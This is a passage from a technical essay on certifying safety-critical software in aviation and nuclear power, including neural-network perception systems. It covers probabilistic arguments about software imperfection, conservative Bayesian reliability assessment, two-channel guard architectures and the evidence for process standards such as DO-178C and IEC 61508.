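The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators issued joint principles for AI in September 2024. Under these principles, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on how autonomous it is. The principles are considerations for developers rather than a standard for certifying a network. A report on the characteristics of AI published by ONR discusses supervision by people and by automatic systems, and treats unpredictable model behaviour as an obstacle to assurance.

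Existing nuclear practice may suit a trained network better than DO-178C. British assessors already use statistical testing with simulated demands, which does not require anyone to understand the network's weights. But operators would also have to show production excellence, which is difficult while developers lack an accepted standard for training networks. An American applicant could assume that the network fails and show that the plant would stay safe anyway. That analysis would have to cover wrong actions as well as missing ones, since a network that controls equipment could start an accident.

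### Doubts about the new activities

According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, the automotive AI standard ISO/PAS 8800 treats it as "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, and calls for a safety argument specific to each project instead. If the standard is right, a developer could complete every step of learning assurance and still have to explain why the result is safe.

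The aviation agencies also have doubts. EASA warns in its concept paper that current technology may not be able to meet some of the paper's objectives. The FAA calls innocuity, the absence of unacceptable side effects, the largest challenge. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA notes that they may not be able to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress testing to look for such behaviour. In 2024, NASA researchers listed the evidence needed to certify a fixed network but gave only preliminary suggestions for a process that would use that evidence.

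The requirement for complete data may be the weakest point. A developer can check that the images include every kind of weather and time of day on its list, but not a condition that nobody thought to list, such as the black rubber that tyres leave on a busy runway. If the detector is sensitive to that rubber, tracing the data to the list will not reveal the gap, and test images gathered to the same list may not reveal it either. EASA funds research into ways of judging whether data are complete and representative, but any such method has to start from some idea of what could matter to the network. A problem that nobody anticipated may first appear during monitoring in service. That is tolerable if the worst result is an abandoned landing, which is a good reason to begin with less critical functions. It does little to help a developer who wants approval for Level A.

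## Whether evidence of correctness can support a failure rate

Rushby asked how evidence that aircraft software is correct can show that it fails rarely enough. If assessors can turn that evidence into a bound on failures, aviation has a kind of quantified proof. Otherwise, nobody can compare the evidence with the permitted failure rate.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, describe two extreme positions on critical software. Those who take the "statistical" position want inferences from realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionists" want convincing signs that the software has no defects. The two positions are hard to compare directly because their requirements are stated in different terms. One way to connect them is to treat freedom from faults as something an assessor can believe with more or less confidence.

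### Possible perfection

In this literature, a perfect program is one that will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Rushby distinguishes this from correctness, which engineers judge against written requirements. A fuel-management program is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks as its requirements specify. It is perfect only if it keeps the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied, which a mistake in the requirements could prevent. A perfect program may still contain harmless bugs.

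Few people would accept that a particular Level A program is certainly perfect, but they might concede that it is possibly perfect, and more likely to be so than a Level B program. An assessor can express this as a probability of imperfection, which is the degree of belief that the program contains any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains such a probability with an urn containing every program that comparable teams could have written for the same problem with the same methods. Developing a program is like drawing one of them from the urn.

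The chance that the program fails on its next demand is then

P(fail) = P(fail if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fail if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero, which leaves

P(fail) = P(imperfect) × P(fail if imperfect).

Suppose an assessor thinks a program has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a dangerous fault, and that if it does, it will fail on 1 demand in 1,000. The probability of failure on a given demand is then 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if learning more about one would not change the assessor's opinion of the other. Rushby admits that his short version oversimplifies this step, as well as the conversion between failures per demand and failures per hour.

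### What nuclear power and aviation assume

Rushby uses the formula to contrast the two industries. Assessors of nuclear protection systems in effect set the probability of imperfection to 1. They assume that the software has faults, and test it until they can show that it fails on fewer than about one demand in 1,000. They also examine how the developers worked, but don't include this evidence in the calculation. If they accepted that good development leaves at most a 1 in 10 chance of a dangerous fault, they would only have to show a failure rate below one in 100, which would take 460 failure-free demands instead of 4,600.

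Aviation authorities in effect set the other factor to 1, as though a faulty program were certain to fail. The probability of imperfection alone would then have to be one in a billion to support a limit of 10⁻⁹. In his slides *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby considers even one in ten million unlikely, since it would mean that only one of ten million Level A systems would ever suffer a critical failure.

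His 2011 paper estimates what Level A might really deliver. At that time nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software, but software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents. The programs concerned had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he put the failure rate of recent software at about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. Rushby supposed that these tests would implicitly show that any faulty software fails less than once in 1,000. Dividing one figure by the other gives

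10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

so Level A may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about one in 10,000.

Both inputs are rough judgements, and most of the incidents were not catastrophes. Also, if faulty programs fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the chance that a program is faulty must be more than one in 10,000 to produce the same failure rate. If they fail once in 100,000 hours, that chance would be one in 100. In his slides, Rushby supposes that Level A achieves a probability of imperfection below one in 100, which he calls "not unreasonable".

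### Surviving the life of a fleet

A 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault seems hopelessly far from 10⁻⁹. But the requirement in words is only that nobody expects the failure during the life of all aircraft of the type. The chance that a program survives n flights without a dangerous failure is

P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − q)ⁿ,

where q is the probability that an imperfect program fails on a flight. The second part shrinks as the flights add up, but the first does not depend on n at all. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that a program is perfect can be at least 99 per cent sure that it will outlast the fleet.

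This can hold even when the average failure rate is too high. Suppose that each flight lasts an hour, and that a program has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, in which case it would fail on one flight in 1,000. The probability of failure on the first flight is then 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the limit. Yet the program has a 99 per cent chance of never failing, whereas one known to fail on one flight in 100,000 would almost certainly fail within a million flights.

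Rushby thinks this is how software certification really works, but acknowledges it explains only the requirement in words, not the figure of 10⁻⁹. Even the requirement in words is harder to meet for a whole aircraft. If an airliner had ten Level A programs and assessors were 99 per cent sure of each, there could be a 10 per cent chance that at least one was faulty. A passenger would also want to know how often an imperfect program would fail, because it might crash the aircraft on every flight.

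### Adding test results to a prior belief

Testing can rule out the worst of those cases. To combine test results with earlier confidence, a Bayesian assessor would normally have to say how probable every possible failure rate is, which experts find very difficult. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend. An assessor might be 95 per cent confident that the program has no dangerous fault, but have no opinion about how often it would fail if it had one. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

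Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out the least favourable case. All of the remaining 5 per cent goes on a single failure probability q. A large q would probably have shown up in testing, and a tiny one would do little harm later, so the worst value lies in between. After n hours without failure, the chance of surviving another m hours is

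[0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

The q that makes this smallest gives a guaranteed minimum. The results differ greatly from those for an assessor who starts with no opinion.

| Further hours after n failure-free hours | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Minimum chance of no failure, with 95% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50% | 98.7% |
| 10n | 9% | 96.4% |
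| 100n | 1% | 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the benefit by saying that n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. The factor of ten is not a threshold, and little of the confidence comes from the test, because the assessor already had at least 95 per cent confidence before it began. In the least favourable case, the test reduces the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours from 5 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

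Zhao and colleagues note that, in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect, because the program might have a fault that almost never causes a failure. They therefore suggest claiming "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the system would probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years would have a 99 per cent chance of never failing if its probability of failure on demand were 10⁻⁴.

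Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable beliefs depend on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model, so an assumption that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. The calculation above assumes that failures on different runs are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak and runs may be correlated, more successes can eventually make a conservative assessor less confident.

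### Extending the claim year by year

Tests before certification cannot cover a tenth of a fleet's lifetime, but they need to cover only about a tenth of its first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that an aircraft type will fly a billion hours, but only about 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are in service. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year. If the year passes without a failure, the manufacturer has 110,000 hours of experience, which supports a claim for roughly the next million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The total doubt over successive years stays within the original 5 per cent, because a program without dangerous faults survives every year.

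Each step assumes that the future will resemble the past, but a software update, a new route or data that build up in memory could make that assumption false. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving cars in which the assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence in the software and has seen it handle 200 scenarios in new conditions without failure. Adding a failure-free record of 1,000 scenarios from the old conditions raises the confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent. More experience from the old conditions adds hardly anything, because the confidence it can support is limited by the assessor's initial beliefs, including how likely the new conditions were to be no harder than the old ones.

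A failure in service also breaks the chain, but it need not end the programme, because the FAA can order a repair or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and fixing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying while faults are being fixed.

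Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence, but points out that early users bear more risk. They agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but reply that this is ethical as long as the estimate is always low enough. They compare this with the British practice of showing that a risk is tolerable and then reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

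The reply depends on the first estimate being sound. The program does not get safer as hours without failure accumulate. If it has a serious fault, the first passengers are likely to encounter it, as in Strigini's example of new airliner types. With 95 per cent prior confidence, the guaranteed minimum leaves up to a 3.6 per cent chance of a dangerous failure in the first year, which few people would call tolerable for an airliner. With 99 per cent confidence, the chance is up to about 0.7 per cent. An authority that wanted a much lower figure would need more prior confidence or more testing.

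### One reliable channel and one possibly perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for systems like Sizewell B's also relies on possible perfection, since it multiplies the pfd of one channel by the probability that the other is imperfect. It requires the second channel to be simple enough to be plausibly perfect, and the two channels to share very little equipment. "Perfect" must mean that the channel does not fail on any demand, so a proof of correctness is not enough by itself. If final testing or verification finds one fault in that channel, the claim that it may be perfect no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would have the developer replace the whole channel.

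To allow for a misunderstanding that the designers of both channels share, assessors also estimate C, the probability of a mistake that defeats both. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 10⁻⁵, the complex channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, and the simple one has a 10⁻² chance of being imperfect. The bound is then about

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If the developers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults, so doubts about what the channels share soon limit how strong a claim can be made for the pair.

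Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95 per cent confident that the first channel's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that the second channel's probability of imperfection is also below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This leaves a 15 per cent chance that the pfd is higher, by an unknown amount.

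Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how much such a doubt can cost. If an expert has doubt x that the pfd is below y, and says nothing more, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as

x + y − xy.

Some engineers have reportedly argued that 99 per cent confidence in a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵ justifies treating 10⁻³ as certain. The formula gives about 10⁻², which is ten times worse. Even a claim that the system never fails would need 99.9 per cent confidence to support 10⁻³.

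Nuclear regulators met a version of this problem at Sizewell B. The software-based system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger reliability claim. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody clearly established how confident the regulator had to be in the new figure.

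### Where the prior confidence comes from

All these calculations start from a number that somebody must justify, and Ladkin (2005) thinks nobody can do so for very low failure rates. To become confident through testing that a program fails less than once in a million hours, an assessor must already be about that confident before testing. He argues that this is impossible because even the best developers leave a fault in every few thousand lines of code.

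His objection is strong for large programs and weaker for small ones. The smart-card developer he admired left 0.04 defects per thousand lines. If defects occurred at random at that density, a program of 1,000 lines would have about a 96 per cent chance of containing none, and one of 100,000 lines about a 2 per cent chance. The chance of containing no dangerous defects would be higher, because many defects are harmless. But a count of coding defects may leave out mistakes in the requirements, which can also make a program imperfect.

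Service records could provide more direct evidence. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. The sample would then consist of programs, of which there are not many. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one Level A program in 100 is imperfect, an investigator would need about 300 comparable programs without a dangerous failure. Rushby's figure of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000. Each program would also have to run long enough for its faults to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' urn, all the programs solve the same problem, and a manufacturer normally draws only one.

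The remaining source is expert opinion. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* proposed asking certifiers about one group of DO-178C objectives at a time. Certifiers might estimate, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met all seven objectives for reviewing low-level requirements might ever fail because those requirements were flawed. Researchers would then combine the answers into a figure for the whole standard and check whether certifiers found the reasoning plausible. This would at least make certifiers' beliefs explicit, but they could agree on a number and all be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby conceded that there was no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, but considered figures between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified channel.

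An assessor can also do without perfection. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that a program starts with N faults and show, under fairly standard assumptions, that after t hours of use its expected failure rate is at most

N ÷ (2.718 × t).

This bound needs only an estimate of the number of faults, which developers may be able to base on past projects. It cannot support a very low failure rate early in a system's use, because even with a single fault it falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour only after about 370 million hours.

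Evidence of correctness can support a failure rate, but only through a belief about faults that someone has to justify separately. For small and thoroughly analysed programs, a probability of imperfection of perhaps one in 100 seems defensible, but one in a billion does not.

### A neural network with known errors

For most neural networks that interpret images, the formula is much less helpful. The runway detector misplaces the runway on one landing in 1,000, so its developer already knows that it is imperfect. If each of those errors is dangerous, P(imperfect) is 1 and the formula becomes

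P(fail) = 1 × P(fail if imperfect).

This leaves only the measured error rate. Better records of how the developer gathered the images and trained the network may make that measurement more trustworthy, but they cannot reduce the first factor. The survival formula also loses the term that does not shrink with time, so the detector has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 landings without a dangerous error, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000. Nuclear assessors assume that all software is in the same position as this network, and testing can support claims of perhaps 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

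Having no known errors is not enough for a network to qualify as quasi-perfect. Its developer would need a positive reason to think that it has no dangerous fault, and Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody understands a trained network well enough to give one. One exception is the combined collision-avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues checked against every entry in a table, though only for those entries. A network that acts very rarely could also qualify through testing alone. If a network in a reactor protection system handled 46,000 realistic test demands without failure, an assessor could be 99 per cent confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 10⁻⁴, which is low enough for the 100 demands expected in the plant's lifetime.

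The two-channel result still applies when the network is imperfect, because only one channel needs to be possibly perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays within a set block of airspace. A guard made of conventional systems uses navigation to detect when the aircraft is about to leave the block and guidance to turn it back. If the AI would leave the block on one flight in 1,000 and the guard has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for shared mistakes again gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight.

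A perfect guard for the runway detector would catch every error, including those in low sun, so the developer would not have to assume that the detector and guard fail independently. But the guard would need a reliable way to locate the runway. If it used a second neural network with known errors, its probability of imperfection would also be 1, and multiplying by that probability would not lower the bound.

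## Whether process standards are known to lower failure rates

An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that a Level A program has no dangerous fault is probably relying on its developer having followed DO-178C. This makes sense only if following the standard makes dangerous faults rare. Airliners have flown with software written under DO-178C and its predecessors since the 1980s, and their safety record is very good. But the same aircraft had experienced manufacturers, long flight-test programmes and two pilots, so it is hard to tell how much the standard contributed to that record.

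### The airline record

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Holloway makes almost the same claim about fatal commercial accidents in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper written some time after September 2012, and calls the evidence that DO-178B has succeeded "quite strong". Both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part.

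Both writers also credit software with saving lives. Disoriented crews used to fly working aircraft into the ground, and Rushby says such accidents once caused half of all aviation deaths. Warning systems that depend on software have nearly eliminated them. This is a good argument for putting software on aircraft, but it doesn't show how rarely the software fails, because a program can prevent many more deaths than it causes and still fail more often than once in a billion hours.

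The Airbus A320 family, which has had fly-by-wire controls since the 1980s, offers a way to put a number on the record. Fortune (2025) reported 12,155 deliveries by early August of that year. An undated entry in Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, gives 12,472 deliveries and a total of 328 million block hours, which include taxiing as well as flight. That is about 26,000 hours per aircraft, or nine years of flying at 3,000 hours a year, which is plausible for a fleet that is still growing. If software has never caused the loss of one of these aircraft, the formula for failure-free testing gives, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most

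3 ÷ 328 million ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

This bound is nine times the limit of 10⁻⁹. To bring it down to the limit, the aircraft now in service would each have to fly 3,000 hours a year for nearly another 80 years, with no software-caused loss among them.

The comparison is slightly too strict, because the limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, while a crash record covers all of them together. If an airliner has 100 such conditions, as the regulators assumed, their combined limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The A320's record would then put the total for software at about one-eleventh of that. The average condition would be well within its limit, although a single condition could still reach up to nine times its limit.

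The bound also depends on who decides what caused an accident. Investigators blamed the crew for the A320 accident at Warsaw but also noted deficiencies in the software. Counting it as a loss caused by software gives a bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

The failure rate an assessor can claim also depends on which flight hours the assessor counts, because Airbus and its suppliers have changed the software many times since the 1980s. Airbus reports more than 44 million flight hours for the A320neo, the newest version of the family. An assessor who counted only those hours could claim a failure rate no lower than about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, even if no A320neo had been lost through a software fault.

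Crashes are so rare that less serious failures may be better evidence of the software's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of FAA records on avionics systems whose failures had led the agency to issue airworthiness directives, which order operators to correct a safety problem. The analysis tentatively estimated software failure rates of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for these systems, with a strong caution that trustworthy data were difficult to extract from the records. The sample excludes systems that never failed badly enough to prompt a directive, so typical avionics software may well be more reliable. Rushby's own estimate was about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

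These figures suggest that aircraft software fails rarely compared with almost any other software. They do not show that it meets 10⁻⁹, and they cannot show how often it would have failed under a different development process.

### Other explanations for the record

Rushby thinks the standard probably works, because its requirements come from experience and people apply them diligently. But he lists other possible explanations for much of the record. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have a long-established safety culture. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a problem involving two systems will be missed. New generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart and closely resemble the old ones. Manufacturers also test the complete aircraft extensively.

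Each of these explanations would predict something different if researchers could get the data.

| Explanation | How it could keep crashes rare | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced suppliers | They would write careful code under almost any standard | New and established suppliers, both following DO-178C |
| Whole-aircraft testing | It catches faults that software verification missed | Dangerous faults found before and during these tests |
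| Pilots and backups | They recover before a software failure becomes an accident | Software failures in service, including harmless ones, against accidents |
| Accident investigation | Each incident leads to repairs and better designs | Aircraft types in their first years against the same types later |
| Slow design change | Most new software resembles software that already works | Novel and familiar functions at the same software level |

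Outsourcing may already be providing a natural experiment. Rushby reported in 2011 that the industry was outsourcing a great deal of software to companies without a tradition of safety, and that manufacturers were supervising their suppliers less closely than before. This software should be about as reliable as the rest if reliability comes mainly from the standard, and less reliable if it comes mainly from the culture. But Rushby adds that the companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders usually learn about a program's faults only when an incident leads to a public report.

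The ideal test would randomly assign similar projects to DO-178C or another method, then count failures in service. Even if a regulator allowed this, it would take a long time to get an answer. Suppose software written under the standard fails once in ten million hours, and other software fails twice as often. After 100 million flight hours in each group, the first would have about 10 failures and the second about 20. Even if the standard made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

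Past success is also an uncertain guide to larger programs. According to Rushby, flight software has historically doubled in size every two years, or a thousandfold in 20 years. If the number of faults per thousand lines stays the same, the total grows just as fast. A standard that was adequate for the software of the 1990s might therefore be inadequate now, and the fleet would have to fly for a long time before anyone could tell.

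### MC/DC and the code at Levels A and B

Because failures in service are rare, researchers can instead count the faults that remain in the code. For example, they can compare Level A code with Level B code under DO-178B. Level A adds one objective, MC/DC, and requires more of the work to be independent. If the extra effort is worthwhile, Level A code should have fewer faults.

Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, calls MC/DC extremely costly and says that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. Those benefits are hard to measure. In the earlier pitch-control example, two sets of four tests satisfied MC/DC, but only one found the misplaced brackets. A fair experiment would therefore need many programs with known faults and many sets of tests for each. The sets that satisfy MC/DC could be no larger than the comparison sets, because more tests tend to find more faults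 whichever criterion they satisfy. The experiment would still not measure the other benefits that Rushby sees in MC/DC.

A British assessment of military software is relevant to whether process standards lower failure rates, but it doesn't settle the question. In the 1990s the Ministry of Defence was about to take delivery of the C-130J, a new version of the Hercules transport aircraft. Granville and Harrison (1998) explain that outside companies assessed the aircraft in detail because it contained many safety-critical software systems. The assessors used static analysis, the examination of a program without running it. They might, for instance, look for code that can never execute or values that the program could read before they are set.

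Andy German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported results from work of this kind without naming the aircraft. The systems included automatic flight control, engine control, fuel management and anti-skid brakes, and ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. German found no significant difference between Level A and Level B software in the rate of anomalies that static analysis found. He also reported surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, although DO-178B's tests are supposed to expose it. He concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

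Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J, disputes this conclusion. In an email to other safety engineers (Daniels 2019, *Thorough Test Suite?*), he says time pressure forced the teams to analyse the code before its developers had tested it. Some of the software may have been through the full DO-178B verification process, but most had not. MC/DC can't remove faults from code that nobody has tested, so the comparison provides very little evidence about whether MC/DC works.

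Daniels is not neutral, having defended DO-178 elsewhere with Tudor, but he took part in the work and his objection is specific. His objection leaves a weaker finding, that developers do not seem to have written Level A code more carefully than Level B code in the first place. This is also uncertain, because German gives no separate figures for the two levels.

"Anomaly" is also a broad term. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, recalls about seven categories, ranging from defects that affected the safety of flight to spelling mistakes in the documents. German says that only about 1 per cent of anomalies had safety implications, so a comparison of all anomalies would mostly measure the harmless ones. He puts the safety-critical software on a military aircraft at roughly 500,000 lines, and Ada, one of the languages used, averaged 25 anomalies per thousand lines.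 That rate would give 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them relevant to safety. If the code were split evenly between Level A and Level B, and the Level A half had a fifth fewer safety-related anomalies, the counts would be about 56 and 69, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The comparison also could not have shown much about DO-178B as a whole. Levels A and B had almost the same objectives, so software certified to either level would fail at about the same rate whether or not the standard works. Comparing Level A with Level D, which had fewer than half as many objectives, would have been more informative, but Daniels says the teams looked only at Levels A and B because analysing everything would have cost too much.

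Anomaly rates varied far more between individual programs than between software levels. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. The best had four per thousand and was written in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed so that tools can prove things about the code. Daniels analysed the worst program himself and found that the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. He understands that Lockheed, the aircraft's manufacturer, cancelled that supplier's contract and bought the part elsewhere. He also remembers that the best C program had fewer defects than the average Ada program, so the language was not the only factor. These results fit the view that a good supplier, and a customer who checks, may matter more than the software level.

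### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, connects process to failure rate more explicitly than DO-178C does. Each of its safety integrity levels (SILs) has a numerical failure range for the safety function as a whole. One set of ranges applies to functions that rarely have to act, and another to those that act often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed to confirm the upper limit with 99% confidence |
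|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 45 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 460 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 46,000 |

Suppose a chemical plant needs a SIL 3 system to close a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers calculate the chance that the sensor, the electronics or the valve will fail, and check that the total is below one in 1,000. For the software, the developer instead follows the standard's recommendations for SIL 3, which are set out in tables of techniques for tasks such as design, review and testing. The standard recommends these techniques more strongly at higher levels.

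It is unclear whether the plant's owner may then conclude that the software's probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000, that its failures are so rare that the calculation can ignore them, or only that the developer took as much care as experts think appropriate for that level. The last conclusion gives no probability of failure. In 2011 the standard's users still had not agreed on this, which Littlewood and Strigini called "a poor reflection on our technical community".

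Developers often claim that their software has reached a certain level of reliability because they applied the practices recommended for that level. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2000 that they knew of no evidence that the practices deliver it. It is reasonable to expect a poor process to produce poor software, but nobody could say how much a good one helps. Even if researchers knew the average benefit, it would probably vary so much between programs that an assessor could say little about any particular one.

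Testing could narrow this gap in the evidence for software that acts on demand. Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is statistically impractical, but the last column of the table shows that testers could check SIL 2 and SIL 3 programs with a practical number of realistic demands. Someone could test a few dozen programs developed for each level and count how many meet the limit. The results would show whether the recommended techniques usually deliver the required reliability at these levels, and might suggest how far to trust them at SIL 4. The obstacles are probably commercial, as suppliers have little reason to let outsiders test their products and publish the failures.

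Evidence is also lacking for particular techniques. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that tools for formal proof had improved and engineers had more experience with them, but nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Such a record would take little effort to keep, and assessors could use it to decide how much confidence a proof deserves, which is now largely a matter of opinion.

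### The case for direct evidence

If process is a poor guide to reliability, a regulator can ask for evidence about the product instead, as the National Research Council committee recommended in 2007. Under the committee's approach, a developer must state explicitly which properties the system has and which assumptions about its surroundings they depend on, preferably with a numerical level of dependability. The developer must support these claims with evidence, organised so that an outsider can review the argument for perhaps a tenth of the cost of constructing it. The developer also needs expertise, because the committee would not require any particular process or method.

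The developer would claim that the program that closes the valve always sends the signal to close within, say, half a second of high pressure. The evidence might be an analysis showing that no path through the code can delay the signal longer than that, together with tests on the real hardware. The committee warned that developers can rarely assemble such a case after finishing the software, because the design has to make the important properties easy to check. It also accepted that some systems people want may be impossible to build to an adequate standard with current technology.

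Jackson, whose article draws heavily on the committee's work, thinks that following a particular method cannot yet count as evidence that a program is good, although he allows that it might one day. He compares software with cars, for which American authorities record every fatal accident, about 40,000 deaths a year when he wrote. Researchers have used such data to show, for example, that the stiffness and height of pickup trucks endanger other drivers. No agency keeps comparable records for software. Companies can predict the defect rates of their own product families from past projects, but there is hardly any data for the industry as a whole.

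The committee's proposal needs the same kind of test. Direct evidence has a logical advantage, since an analysis of the valve program is about that specific program. But reviewers can overlook mistakes in an argument, and only data could show whether systems approved this way fail less often than systems approved under DO-178C. Aviation at least has a long safety record, even if nobody can say exactly what produced it.

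### Writing out DO-178C's missing argument

In September 2012 NASA and the FAA began a project to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. Holloway points out that without knowing why the standard has succeeded, nobody can predict with much accuracy whether it will continue to succeed.

He first sorted the 71 objectives for Level A by the part they would probably play in such an argument. He placed 21 in the main argument that the software is correct. For example, the executable code must comply with the high-level requirements, and a program that fails to comply cannot be correct. Another 36 affect only how confident someone should be in that argument. For instance, a line of code that testers never ran may still be right, but there is less reason to believe it is. The other 14 provide context, such as agreement with the authority on how the developer will comply. For Level B,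 the numbers were 20, 35 and 14.

On this preliminary count, about half of the work at Level A serves to justify belief in the program's correctness, which helps explain the lack of data. Checking a program that is already correct may leave it unchanged and still be useful to the people who must decide whether to fly it. A study that counted only the faults each activity removed would not measure this benefit.

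Holloway also identified the assumption on which the whole standard depends, which is that confidence in the software's correctness is enough for confidence that it will not contribute to unsafe conditions. The assumption applies only if other engineers have adequately analysed the aircraft's hazards, have given the software team every requirement needed for safety, and will examine any new requirements the team adds.

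Some evidence suggests that process standards are least effective against faulty requirements. Rushby concluded in 2011, from incident reports and anecdotes, that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. He infers that DO-178B is effective, though expensive, at removing mistakes in the code. The lack of programming errors is probably the best evidence for the standard, because coding is the part of the work it controls most closely, though experienced suppliers might have written equally good code without it. Because the failures that still occur come from requirements, more code reviews and tests would do little to prevent them.

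## What failures of certified software reveal

Investigators and regulators have documented several aircraft software failures in enough detail to roughly check Rushby's view that faulty requirements cause essentially all such failures. The worst, on the Boeing 737 MAX, killed 346 people.

Separating requirements errors from implementation errors needs a rule, because with hindsight one can blame almost any failure on a missing requirement. Here, a failure counts as an implementation error if the program did not meet its written requirements, whether the mistake was in the detailed design or the code. If the program met its requirements, or if they did not cover the situation that arose, the failure counts as a requirements error.

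### A failed sensor that came back

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 bound for Kuala Lumpur was climbing away from Perth when its instruments showed it approaching its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle commanded more power, and the aircraft pitched up again and climbed 2,000 feet. He flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

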